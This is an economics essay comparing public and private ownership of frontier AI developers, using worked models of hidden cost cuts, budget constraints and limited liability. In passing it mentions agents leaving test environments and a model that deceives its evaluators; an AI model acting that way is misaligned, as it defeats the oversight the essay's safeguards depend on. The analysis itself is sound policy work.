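In AI, an agreed estimate of risk is hard to get. Suppose experts agree only that dropping a set of tests adds between one in a million and one in a thousand to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected damage is then between $10 million and $10 billion. An official who gives the upper figure a weight of 1%, and the lower figure the rest, should count about $110 million as a cost of dropping the tests. One who gives the upper figure a weight of 50% should count about $5 billion. No existing record shows which official is right, and an official could easily count no cost at all.

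### The owner sees the savings but not the danger

The accounts show the saving from a cut but not a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. So suppose the official counts the whole saving and none of the damage.

The private manager cuts exactly as much as before, because he ignored the damage anyway. His condition is still c′ = 1, which gives e = 4. The public manager still needs the official's consent, but the official now judges each idea by its saving alone. The manager's condition changes from (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 to

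(λ/2)c′ = 1,

which gives e = 0.25. Neither manager puts any effort into safety improvements. An official who cannot tell a better safeguard from a worse one will not pay extra for it, so i = 0 under both owners. The surplus is then

private: 8 − 4 − 4θ = 4 − 4θ

public: 2 − 0.25 − 0.25θ = 1.75 − 0.25θ.

Public and private ownership are equally good at θ = 0.6. When the official could see the damage, private ownership was better up to a θ of about 0.99. Public ownership now does better in the comparison, even though the official has lost the ability that justified it, because private ownership loses more value when nobody can see an improvement. It loses the private manager's improvements, which were worth 3 after subtracting his effort, while public ownership loses improvements worth only 1.75.

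Under public ownership, the surplus from cuts falls very little when the official cannot see safety, and at θ = 1 it rises from 1.28 to 1.50. It rises because a public manager who has to answer for the damage cuts less than the ideal amount.

The public manager does make different cuts when the official cannot see safety. Suppose all cuts offer the same savings, but half are harmless and half do damage of 2 per unit of effort, so the average is still 1. If the official can tell the two kinds apart, the public manager puts about 31% of his cost-cutting effort into the dangerous kind. If the official can't, he puts half of it there, as the private manager always does. An official who knows only the average could charge 1 against every unit of effort, which would reduce the public manager's total effort from 0.25 to 0.16. Half of that effort would still go into dangerous cuts, because the manager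 would gain nothing by avoiding them.

Both owners therefore now invest nothing in invisible safety and allow the same mix of cuts, but they still differ in the number of cuts. The private manager puts sixteen times as much effort into cutting costs, because he keeps the whole saving and the public manager keeps a quarter of it. This gap does not come from concern for safety, since an official who cared nothing about catastrophes would produce the same figures.

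Public ownership becomes better at θ = (2 − λ)/(2 + λ). This threshold is 0.33 if the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1) and 1 if anybody could take over his ideas (λ = 0).

The result depends heavily on the assumption that public employees gain less from savings. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gives a legal reason for this. Government agencies cannot lawfully keep their earnings for the private benefit of their members. They also have less freedom than companies to deploy staff and equipment, and they must serve goals that others choose.

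*Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, rejects the assumption that private contractors invariably cut costs and innovate more than public employees, if government can set the terms by regulation. It calls the claims of Hart and others "evidence-free". The objection is a fair criticism of the number sixteen, which comes from a λ chosen for illustration. It is weaker on dangerous cuts, because a regulator can set terms for staffing, pay and prices but cannot specifically forbid dangerous cuts if it doesn't know which ones they are.

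### Refusing every cut

An official who suspects that some cuts are dangerous may refuse them all. The public manager then has no reason to look for savings. Since nobody pays for improvements either, he delivers only the basic service, and the surplus is 0.

Refusing everything is better than private ownership once θ exceeds 1, but θ must exceed 7 before it is better than a public owner who approves everything. The public manager makes few cuts, and in this example the first cuts save the most, so giving them up is worthwhile only if they are very harmful.

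A θ of 7 is far outside the range that the 1997 model allows, because an extra cut would then destroy more than it saves, but it may not be extreme for AI. At that level, the public manager's cuts save 2 and do damage of 1.75. In the earlier example of dropping a set of tests to save ten million dollars, the proportions are the same if the cut raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.9 in a million. The choice between approving everything and refusing everything therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

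Officials who decide case by case will also approve slightly too many cuts. The manager has already spent the effort of working out a cut by the time he presents it, so the official ignores that effort, compares a saving of 2 with damage of 0.25θ, and refuses only if θ exceeds 8. When θ is between 7 and 8, the state would do better to announce in advance that it will refuse, and then do so.

A milder policy is to reward the manager less for making cuts. When the official counts only savings, the public surplus is 4λ − λ²(1 + θ). At θ = 3, that is 0 if the manager is irreplaceable and 1 if λ is ½. When damage is invisible and serious, public ownership can therefore do better if the manager keeps less of the gain from his ideas, whereas in the original model it always did better if he kept more. The civil service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose for public AI laboratories looked like a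 weakness earlier but would be a safeguard here, though it would also discourage the staff's useful ideas.

### What would reverse the result

A government can easily remove the public owner's remaining advantage, which is that its manager gains little from haste. A government that fears losing a race to a rival country may value a month saved at much more than a month's payroll. If the official values each dollar of savings at v dollars, the public manager's condition becomes (λ/2)vc′ = 1. At v = 4, he cuts costs as deeply as the private manager. At v = 6, his effort rises to 9 and the surplus, with savings counted at their ordinary value, is 3 − 9θ, which is below the private figure for every θ. A private developer racing for customers may also value speed beyond the money it saves, so the comparison depends on whether the government or the developer values speed more.

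Visible improvements favour private ownership again. Suppose effort on capability, which buyers can see and will pay for, is worth 4√k, where k is the amount of effort. The private manager chooses k = 1 and the public manager k = 0.25, as they did for quality in the original model. Public ownership then becomes better only when θ reaches 0.93. If capability is worth twice as much, the threshold rises to 1.93.

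The turning point of 0.93 assumes that effort on capability does no hidden damage. If each unit of that effort does the same hidden damage θ as a unit of cost cutting, the turning point falls to 0.78. The public owner again benefits from a manager who does less of everything.

The table lists these variants. Its last column shows the θ above which public ownership yields the larger surplus, and λ is ½ unless otherwise stated.

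| What the official does | e, private | e, public | Private surplus | Public surplus | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees or estimates the damage | 4 | 4/(4 + θ)² | 7 − 4θ | 1.75 + (28 + 4θ)/(4 + θ)² | 0.99 |
| Counts savings only | 4 | 0.25 | 4 − 4θ | 1.75 − 0.25θ | 0.60 |
| Counts savings only, λ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 − 4θ | 3 − θ | 0.33 |
| Refuses every cut, if the state owns | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4θ | 0 | 1.00 |
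| Counts savings at four times their value, if the state owns | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4θ | 4 − 4θ | None |
| Counts savings and pays for capability | 4 | 0.25 | 7 − 4θ | 3.5 − 0.25θ | 0.93 |
| The same, with capability worth twice as much | 4 | 0.25 | 16 − 4θ | 8.75 − 0.25θ | 1.93 |

Some people would invest in invisible safety without extra pay, so the prediction that nobody will looks too pessimistic. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2004) argue that public agencies and nonprofits whose staff believe in the mission have less need for strong financial incentives when staff and employer share the same aims. In the example, a manager who values safety at a quarter of its worth to society would choose i = 0.25 without any payment, the same level the public manager chose when the official could see and reward his improvements.

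He would do so under either owner, however, so his dedication isn't a reason to prefer either one unless such people prefer to work for one of them. He also needs to know which improvements work, and if he knows no more than anyone else, he may spend his effort on safeguards that do nothing.

### Should the party that cares most be the owner?

Another argument for public ownership does not rely on sluggish employees. AI safety is a public good, meaning everybody benefits from it whether or not they paid. Besley and Ghatak (2001) conclude in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* that the party that values a public good most should own the project, even if the other party does all the investing. Since a state answers for its whole population, it seems to be the natural owner.

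In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an educational charity that has money but cannot do the work. The two cannot write a contract about quality, so they bargain after the government has decided whether to invest.

If the government owns the school, it will complete the improvement even without an agreement, because it still gains 1. The charity knows this, so it gets its 5 without paying. The government foresees that it would spend 2 to gain 1, so it does not invest. If the charity owns the school, neither side gets anything without an agreement, because the charity cannot finish the work alone. They split the total value of 6 equally, so the government invests, spending 2 to gain 3. Giving ownership to the party that cares more weakens that party's bargaining position, which makes it willing to pay.

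The result has limits even when everyone can see quality. Besley and Ghatak find that a profit-seeking firm that places no value on the project itself should still own it if the firm's investment is sufficiently more important than the other party's. That exception could well cover AI developers, whose researchers do most of the inventing. The owner may also run the project in a way that the other party dislikes, as when a church and a government both want a good school but disagree about religious teaching. If the parties disagree enough, the one that cares more about the project may no longer be the best owner.

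Invisible quality undermines the argument more directly. If the charity in the school example cannot tell whether the government has made the improvement, it will pay the same for an improved school as for an unimproved one. The government then compares a cost of 2 with its own benefit of 1 and does not invest, no matter who owns the school. The charity still cares five times as much, but it has no way to reward the government for making the improvement. A state that cares deeply about catastrophic risk would be in the charity's position if it owned a developer and could not tell good safety work from bad.

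### When one side knows more than the other

In the cases so far, neither side has had private information that would help it bargain. Such information changes the ownership comparison in another way, which the economist Patrick Schmitz of the University of Cologne has studied in a series of papers.

Schmitz (2021), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information*, starts from the Besley and Ghatak result. Two partners, A and B, settle who will own a project, and then A invests an amount a in it and B an amount b. The cost of an investment rises with its square and may be lower for one partner. Afterwards each partner finds out whether a unit of the public good is worth 1 or 0 to him. They then negotiate, with a coin toss deciding who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they agree, the project delivers a + b. If they don't, the owner carries on with only his own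 contribution.

When both partners know both valuations, they always agree, and the partner with the higher expected valuation should own the project regardless of who can invest more cheaply. Suppose instead that each partner knows only his own valuation and that A is the owner. A can ask B to contribute b and to pay for the benefit B will get from it. B accepts if the good is worth 1 to him and refuses if it is worth 0. A could always secure B's help by asking for no payment, but Schmitz assumes that each partner is more likely than not to value the good, so A does better on average by asking for payment and risking a refusal. When the good is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, the bargain fails and B's contribution goes unused, although using it would have cost nothing.

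The owner's investment always gets used, whereas the other partner's gets used only if the two agree. The other partner expects this and invests less. This favors giving ownership to the partner who can invest more cheaply, sometimes even if that partner cares less about the result.

Suppose each partner has a 75% chance of valuing the good, and investment costs B twice as much as it costs A. If both valuations are known, Schmitz's formulas give an expected surplus of about 1.27 whoever owns the project. If valuations are private, the expected surplus is 1.17 when A owns the project and 1.07 when B does, so A's ownership yields about 9% more.

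Shared ignorance has the opposite effect. Suppose that neither partner learns what the good is worth to him until after the negotiation. Schmitz does not consider this case, but the result follows from his formulas. Each partner then values a unit at its average of 0.75, and both know it. A asks B to pay 0.75b, B accepts every time, and the surplus returns to 1.27 under either owner. Negotiations fail in Schmitz's model because one side may have private information, but here neither side does, so neither has a reason to hold out.

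So it matters greatly whether the developer has the missing facts about an AI system or nobody does. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, adds private information to the 1997 model. He finds that bargaining then fails in different ways under public and private ownership, and that ownership matters even when the parties can write incentive contracts. Hart's contrary conclusion about hidden information applies to complete contracts.

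A simple example, not Schmitz's own, shows how the failures can differ. Both sides know that a cut does damage of 6. The saving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, but only the manager knows the figure. The cut is worth making if it saves more than 6.

Under private ownership, the manager can make the cut unless the official pays him not to. The official doesn't want to pay more than necessary, and his best offer is 3. Cuts that save between 3 and 6 therefore go ahead although they do more harm than good. Under public ownership, the manager needs permission, and the official's best price for it is 8. Worthwhile cuts that save between 6 and 8 therefore don't happen. The average loss from these decisions is 0.45 under private ownership and 0.20 under public ownership. If the damage were below 5, the loss would be smaller under private ownership.

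If the official can then no longer see the damage and counts it as zero, he offers a private manager nothing, so every cut goes ahead. As the public owner, he still charges 5 for permission because he wants part of the saving, and this stops half of the cuts. Public ownership again leads to fewer cuts for reasons unrelated to safety, and the official cannot tell whether he has stopped the right ones.

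Which owner is better can also depend on how often the private information is favourable. In *When Should the Government Own the Physical Assets*, Schmitz (2024) considers a nongovernmental organisation that invests in a public good and privately learns its quality. Public ownership becomes more attractive when high quality is fairly unlikely, and ownership by the organisation becomes more attractive when it is likely. Applied to AI, this would favour public ownership if a developer knew whether its safeguards worked and they usually didn't. But using this result to choose an owner requires knowing how often safeguards fail, and no such figure exists for safeguards against catastrophe. The developer would also have to care about the public good, as the organisation in Schmitz's model does.

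A government might learn a company's private information without buying the company. *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2025) compares ordinary procurement with a partnership in which officials work inside the project, such as government scientists on a vaccine maker's research team. The contractor may later need to adapt the product, and only the contractor knows what that will cost. Officials inside the project can learn this cost by spending an amount k on investigation.

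Suppose the adaptation is worth 1 to the government and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A government at arm's length offers ½ and misses some worthwhile adaptations, so the expected surplus is 0.375 out of a possible 0.5. Officials in a partnership will investigate whenever k, the cost of investigating, is below 0.25, which yields a surplus of 0.5 − k. This exceeds 0.375 only if k is below 0.125. When k is between 0.125 and 0.25, officials spend money mainly to reduce the contractor's profit, and the project as a whole is worse off than it would be at arm's length.

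In Schmitz's model, officials who pay the cost k always learn the truth. Officials inside a frontier AI developer could likewise learn what the company keeps private, but they could not learn the probability of a catastrophe however much they paid, because the company doesn't know it either.

### Procedure in place of results

In practice, officials who cannot see results usually write procedures, and rarely approve or refuse everything. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* sorts agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. In a production agency, such as a tax office, they can see both. In a craft agency, such as a team of investigators, they can see the results but not the work. In a procedural agency, they can see the work but not the results; Wilson's examples include workplace safety inspection and an army in peacetime. In a coping agency, they can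 see neither.

Schools and colleges are coping agencies, and Sidorkin (2012) describes his own profession this way in *Professional culture and the coping organization*. Colleagues can observe a professor's teaching only now and then, student evaluations are unreliable, and learning is almost impossible to measure. Research can be measured to some extent.

A frontier AI developer combines several of these types. Its capability work is close to production, since managers can watch the engineers and test the model. Routine safety testing is procedural, because managers can count the tests but cannot see the catastrophes they prevented. Research into unfamiliar dangers resembles the work of a coping agency, because managers cannot see whether a researcher thought hard enough. Whether public or private, the developer will find it easier to reward capability than safety, just as a university finds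 it easier to count papers than to measure learning.

Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, explains that police forces have no true measure of overall success, because crime rises and falls for many reasons they do not control. They instead report response times, arrest rates and the share of cases they clear, which may or may not be related to public order. An AI developer could similarly report the number of tests completed, the hours spent on them and the share of staff with safety training. A government can verify these figures, so it can demand them under public or private ownership. To that extent, procedure makes the two kinds of owner more alike.

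How much a procedural rule helps depends on whether the people who wrote it knew which cuts were harmful. Suppose a rule forbids half of all possible cuts, picked without knowledge of which are harmful. In the example where the official counts only savings, the rule halves the effort on cuts under both owners. The surplus falls to 2 − 2θ for the private owner and 0.875 − 0.125θ for the public one, and the turning point stays at θ = 0.6. If the rule instead forbade the harmful half, it would remove all the damage. Private ownership would then be better, because the remaining cuts would be harmless and the private manager would make more of them.

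Fixed procedures also have a drawback that these figures don't include. A manager who must complete a fixed list of tests can't replace a useless test with a better one unless somebody revises the list. The official who approves revisions can't tell an improvement from a cut presented as one. Saying no is safest for the official's career, which brings back the policy of refusing everything.

Wilson observes that private schools and hospitals also lack clear measures of success, but in a competitive market they eventually survive or fail. Their executives have more at stake personally than public ones because their pay and tenure vary more. This gives them stronger reasons to spend time inside the organisation finding out what is going wrong before it shows in the market. That could favour a private AI developer if its customers noticed declining safety and left. But when the failure is a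 catastrophe, the market responds too late to help, and until then executives are watching for lost customers rather than for danger.

Wilson proposes that police give up on citywide statistics and measure small things. A force picks a neighbourhood, counts the drug dealers or the people sleeping rough, changes its tactics and counts again. An owner of an AI developer could similarly count how often agents leave a particular test environment before and after a change in the safeguards. The official could then pay for improvements in these counts, which would restore part of what the 1997 model assumes, but only for the failures counted. Managers would then work on those failures. Whether that made a catastrophe less likely would depend on how closely those failures are connected to catastrophic ones, which the counts cannot show.

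## Does a hard or soft budget restrain a danger that causes no losses?

An owner who cannot tell which cost cuts are dangerous still decides how much money a developer gets, and part of the economic case for private ownership rests on that decision. A private firm that runs out of money usually closes, whereas a state firm can expect the treasury to cover its losses and keep it open. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation a soft budget constraint and blamed it for the inefficiency of many enterprises in socialist economies. A firm that expects no rescue has a hard budget constraint.

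*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) lists the motives for rescuing a failing firm. A lender may hope to recover money it has already put in. The failure of a large firm may drag down its suppliers and banks, which makes it "too big to fail". Officials who approved the firm's plans may want to hide their mistake, and some rescuers take bribes. Governments may also feel responsible for firms they own, or fear unemployment and lost votes. A rescue affects managers' decisions only if they expect it, because an unexpected one comes too late. The expectation affects their decisions even if the firm never needs help.

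### Why a funder cannot refuse

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why even a funder who cares only about profit may be unable to refuse a rescue. In the paper's model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for 1 unit of money to start a project. A good project is finished after one period, while a bad one needs a second unit. The entrepreneur knows at the start which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first unit.

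Suppose a bank has lent 1 to a bad project, which will return 1.5 if the bank lends another 1 to finish it. The bank can't recover the first loan either way, so it compares the second loan with the return of 1.5 and lends again. In total, the project costs 2 and loses 0.5. The bank would have done better to rule out a second loan from the beginning, because an entrepreneur who gains from a finished project but loses from an abandoned one would then have stayed away. But she has no reason to believe the bank, because she knows it will want to break its word once it has made the first loan.

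The bank may keep lending even though it foresees all this. If a good project returns 1.4, a bad one loses 0.5, and three quarters of applicants have a good one, the bank earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175 per applicant. If it could commit to refuse, the bad applicants would not apply and it would earn 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

Dewatripont and Maskin find that spreading credit across banks can commit lenders to refusing bad projects more money. Suppose the first bank has only 1 unit, so a second bank must provide any further funding. A bad project returns 1.5 only if the first bank supervises it closely, and the second bank cannot check whether it does. Since the first bank must share the return, it supervises less. If the expected return drops to 0.9, nobody will put in another unit. Entrepreneurs with bad projects foresee this and don't apply for a loan.

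The budget is hard in this model because lenders are dispersed, and private ownership alone would not make it hard. A private AI developer with one very rich backer could have as soft a budget as a state laboratory. Dewatripont and Maskin add that a funder who cares about society as a whole is even more willing to keep funding a project, because it also counts what the entrepreneur gains. Suppose finishing a project costs a second unit of funding, returns 0.9 to the funder and is worth 0.2 to the entrepreneur. A bank refuses because it would get back less than it lends, while a benevolent government pays because the total gain is 1.1. The official's benevolence, which made public ownership attractive in the 1997 model, weakens financial discipline here.

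### A danger that makes money

A threat to refuse money works only on someone who has to ask for it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, every bad project runs short of money, and the funder can then stop it. The model doesn't include projects that are bad for society but never run short.

Suppose a developer spends 1, earns 3 and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It makes a profit of 2 and needs no second loan. A bank that never refinances and a government that always does would both lend the first unit, get it back and have no further decision to make. If earnings measure the benefit to society, the project does more harm than good on average when a catastrophe costs more than 200. Yet it passes the bank's test by a much wider margin than the good project above, which made a profit of only 0.4.

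Suppose the developer could remove the danger by choosing a safer design that earns 2.5. It would give up 0.5 and no funder would make up the difference, so it chooses the dangerous design whether its budget is hard or soft. After the first round, it can pay for the next one out of profits and no longer needs outside money. If it repeats the project, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 9.6% after ten rounds and 50% after 69.

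Some dangers cost money before they become catastrophic. When an AI agent hacks another company, the developer may face a lawsuit or lose customers. A developer with thin reserves and no hope of rescue has more reason to prevent such incidents than one that expects a rescue. A hard budget can therefore restrain small, visible harms, but it restrains catastrophic ones only to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. For example, a developer that isolates its test environments better after a hack may have done nothing about a model that deceives its evaluators. A catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer, but its owners can lose no more than they have, however large the harm to others.

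### Privatisation as a way of not knowing

Klaus Schmidt gives a different reason why privatisation hardens budgets. *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* (Schmidt 1996) argues that a government knows less about a firm once it has sold it, which makes its threat to cut subsidies believable. *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt 1995) presents a simpler version in which the owner also manages the firm. In that paper, residual control includes access to the firm's accounts, because the owner chooses how to record depreciation and internal prices and can make the firm look more or less costly than it is.

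The firm supplies a public good, and its costs may turn out low or high. A manager can make low costs more likely, but only through effort that nobody else sees. If the state owns the firm, it learns the costs, orders the best amount given those costs, and pays them. Its manager earns a fixed wage, so he has no reason to make the effort. If the firm is private, the government has to rely on what the owner reports, and an owner with low costs would like to claim high ones and keep the difference. To discourage this, the government orders less from any firm that reports high costs. It must also let a firm with low costs keep some profit. The owner earns that profit only if his costs are low, so he works to reduce them.

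In an example with figures that are not Schmidt's, the government values y units at 10y − y²/2, and each unit costs either 2 or 4 to make. The chance of low costs is 25%, or 50% if the manager makes an effort that costs him 1. A state owner orders 8 units when costs are low and 6 when they are high. Its manager makes no effort, and the expected surplus is 21.5. With a private firm, the government cuts the order at high costs from 6 to 4 and lets a low-cost owner keep a profit of 8. Effort then raises the owner's expected profit by 2 and costs him 1, so he makes it. The expected surplus rises to 23, which is 1 short of the ideal 24 because the government orders too little when costs are high.

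To apply this to danger, suppose that each unit does harm of 2 or 4 to the public, production costs nothing, and effort makes the product safer. A state owner that can see the harm still orders 8 units when it is 2 and 6 when it is 4, for a surplus of 21.5. The private owner may also know how harmful his product is, but he doesn't pay for the harm. A dangerous firm gains as much from a large order as a safe one does, so it will accept any terms the government offers to safe firms. The government can therefore only order 6.5 units, the best amount for the average harm. The owner has no reason to make an effort, and the surplus is 21.125.

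If nobody can see the harm, the state owner must also order 6.5 units, and its surplus falls to 21.125 as well.

| What is uncertain | Who learns it | Surplus, state-owned | Surplus, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | The owner | 21.5 | 23 |
| Harm to the public | The owner | 21.5 | 21.125 |
| Harm to the public | Nobody | 21.125 | 21.125 |

Schmidt's argument for privatisation holds only if the owner knows the hidden fact and has money depending on it. Production costs meet both conditions. When an owner knows how dangerous his product is but doesn't bear the harm, the state has the advantage. When neither a private owner nor the state knows the danger, neither has an advantage. The state's small advantage in the second row also depends on the assumption that only an owner can see inside the firm. METR learned a good deal about Anthropic without owning it, and a regulator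 with similar access could remove much of the state's advantage.

Selling the firm still hides its production costs from the government, so the private owner still has strong reasons to cut them. He will do so by dangerous means as readily as by harmless ones.

Schmidt also discusses a proposal by the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz that would avoid this. The government would auction the right to run the firm and promise to pay the winner the full social value of whatever it produced, so the owner would count every harm as his own loss. But this would require a complete contract, which for a frontier AI developer would have to put a price on the chance of a catastrophe.

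### Tight money and slower growth

A defender of hard budgets can reply that they can restrain the danger even if lenders never think about catastrophe. Training a frontier model is expensive, and Schneier and Sanders point out that the model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A developer that spends ahead of its revenue, unlike the profitable one in the example, must keep going back to investors. If larger models are more dangerous, investors who refuse to pay for them reduce the danger.

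The reply is sound but incomplete, because investors decide which developers to refuse based on expected profit. They would cut off a careful developer that loses money before a reckless one that makes a profit. Limited funding therefore lowers the risk mainly when it affects all developers.

A tight budget also puts pressure on safety work, which brings in little revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that risk is proportional to spending on scale divided by spending on safety, and that a developer spending 90 on scale and 10 on safety loses 30% of its budget. If it keeps safety at 10 and cuts scale to 60, the risk falls by a third. If it cuts both by 30%, the risk stays the same. If it halves safety spending and puts the remaining 65 into scale, the risk rises by 44%.

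Dewatripont and Maskin's own results give some reason to expect the last of these. They find that dispersed lenders are good at stopping bad projects but also discourage good ones that pay off slowly. Suppose a capable entrepreneur can choose between a one-period project that gains 0.4 and a two-period project that gains 0.6. If lenders are small, she may be unable to finance the second period, so she takes the quick project. Research on how to control future models is also slow. A large, patient lender would help if the research eventually earned money, but research that only makes a catastrophe less likely might never earn any.

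A soft budget can even reduce hidden cost cuts. In the earlier worked example, a private owner keeps all of every saving and puts 4 units of effort into cuts. If he expects a rescuer to absorb half of any extra cost, he in effect keeps only half of each saving, and his effort falls to 1. Ignoring improvements, the surplus changes from 4 − 4θ to 3 − θ, where θ is the damage from a unit of cutting, so the soft budget is better whenever θ exceeds one third. The figures are the same for a state-owned developer with an irreplaceable manager and an official who sees only savings, so an expected rescue weakens a private owner's reasons to economise much as public ownership does.

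A hard budget therefore lowers catastrophic risk by slowing the developer's growth, but raises it by pushing the developer to spend less on whatever its customers don't notice. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the risk comes from scale and how much from carelessness, and nobody has measured either.

### Do private AI developers face hard budgets?

The comparison so far has assumed that a private developer expects no rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, cast doubt on that assumption when she suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for computing infrastructure expected to cost more than $1 trillion. Loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", she said, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). She soon withdrew the suggestion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,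 wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "make bad business decisions", as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. But OpenAI had also asked for data centers to qualify for federal manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware. Those incentives would be a subsidy rather than a rescue, and a firm that receives a subsidy can still go bankrupt.

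Lenders accept less interest when they expect the government to repay them if a developer fails, even without a formal guarantee. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion for a year, its lenders see a 5% chance of getting nothing back, and a safe loan pays 4%. The lenders need about 9.5% interest to break even. If they think the government would repay them in half of such failures, they need only about 6.7%. The developer saves $2.8 billion a year, which it can spend on a larger model.

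David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Friar that there would be no federal bailout. The country had at least five major frontier developers, he wrote, and "if one fails, others will take its place" (quoted by ITPro). That is a good reason to let a single developer fail through its own mistakes, but it offers little guidance if the whole industry collapses, because the other developers would be in trouble too.

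By late 2026, members of Congress were worrying about such a collapse. In October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution opposing any rescue of AI companies or of the banks exposed to them. The resolution, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026), puts the debt of AI-related firms in the trillions of dollars, much of it raised in opaque private credit markets. In November, Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) that investors may be gambling on a rescue like that of 2008. He writes that the industry will invest nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and that it borrows from "an increasingly consolidated group of investors and lenders". If he is right about the lenders, the industry is losing the dispersed credit that makes refusal believable in Dewatripont and Maskin's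 model.

These politicians want to harden the budget by announcing a refusal in advance, and the model explains why that is difficult. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) notes that the resolution is nonbinding and leaves existing laws on financial assistance and bankruptcy unchanged. Democrats won the House a few days after Casar introduced it (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*), so a later vote could give it more weight. But a future Congress could decide that a rescue costs less than a crash. Schiff himself recalls that both parties reluctantly approved the 2008 rescue. The resolution also offers direct help for the workers, households and pension savers whom a crash would hurt. This could make a refusal easier to keep to, because Congress would have less reason to protect them by saving the companies.

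A public shareholding could work in the other direction. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares in July 2026. In an interview published on 1 October, President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake. Even a stake without votes would affect the budget constraint, because it would give the government an investment to protect. A 5% holding would be a weak reason for a rescue by itself, but officials who had praised the purchase might not want it to become worthless.

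Private developers' budgets therefore seem to lie between hard and soft. They have no guarantee of rescue, and politicians of both parties have spoken against one. But their debts are large enough to give any government a motive to step in, and their lenders know it. A state developer's budget, though soft, may also be small. Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages about $200 billion a year of research and development in all fields, while Schiff expects the AI industry to invest nearly $1 trillion. A state laboratory could therefore train smaller models than a private developer, even if only the private developer risks closure.

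Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise failed developers would keep the laboratories running without rescuing their investors. They call OpenAI and Anthropic "too valuable to let die" but want no golden parachute for executives or investors. Shareholders would therefore face a hard budget, and the laboratories a soft one. If lenders also expected to lose their money, the plan would give them no reason to charge the developers less interest. The threat of nationalisation would discourage reckless growth to a degree that depends on what the people in charge want. A founder who wants to be rich would fear it almost as much as bankruptcy, but one who mainly wants to build powerful AI might welcome it.

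After the takeover, Schneier and Sanders would limit the resources for training according to costs and benefits to the public. Their concerns are energy use and duplicated effort, but such a limit could also restrain a danger that makes money, because it would apply even if the developer still had money to spend. Officials would have to set the limit without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, and they could set it only for companies that investors had given up on. In November 2026 investors were still buying Anthropic's shares, and a developer whose dangerous models kept earning three times their cost would stay privately owned.

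## What if the harm is larger than anything the owner can lose?

A developer that profits from dangerous models would have a reason to make them safer if it had to pay for the harm they caused. The law can require this through strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they were not careless. But nobody can pay more than they have. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a party behaves.

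Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the company can lose at most $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

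For an owner with wealth W who might do harm D, only the smaller of the two counts. Suppose a precaution costs k and lowers the chance of disaster by Δp. Society should want it whenever

k < Δp × D,

but an owner who cares only about money takes it only when

k < Δp × min(W, D).

### One precaution, two owners

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a precaution would halve that chance. The table compares a company worth $1 trillion with a state that could lose at most $6 trillion in taxes and emergency spending. All figures are illustrative. The last three columns show how much the precaution reduces expected losses, before subtracting its cost.

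| Harm | Cost of precaution | Gain to society | Gain to the company | Gain to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion (declines) | $30 billion (accepts) |
| $100 trillion | $200 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion (declines) | $30 billion (declines) |

A value of $1 trillion is realistic for a frontier developer. ThePrint reported that Anthropic was valued at close to that figure ahead of its stock market offering. Even a company worth twice as much would gain only $10 billion from the precaution and would still decline it.

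In this example, the choice of owner matters only for precautions that cost between $5 billion and $30 billion. Both owners take precautions that cost less and refuse those that cost more. As the possible harm grows, the most worth spending on a precaution rises from $50 billion to $500 billion, but the range where ownership matters stays the same, so a richer owner solves a smaller part of the problem.

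The state would lose its $6 trillion even if the company owned the developer. In the first case, it could therefore pay the company between $15 billion and $30 billion to take the precaution, and both would be better off. This works if a contract can specify the precaution and a court can check it. Otherwise, the state has to own the developer to be sure the precaution is taken. In the second case, no such deal is possible, because the state and the company together gain far less than $200 billion.

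A benevolent government would count all the harm to people, not just the losses to its treasury, so it would accept both precautions. But a government may care only about its own citizens. If a quarter of the harm fell on them, it would gain only $12.5 billion from the precaution in the first case and $125 billion in the second, so it would decline both.

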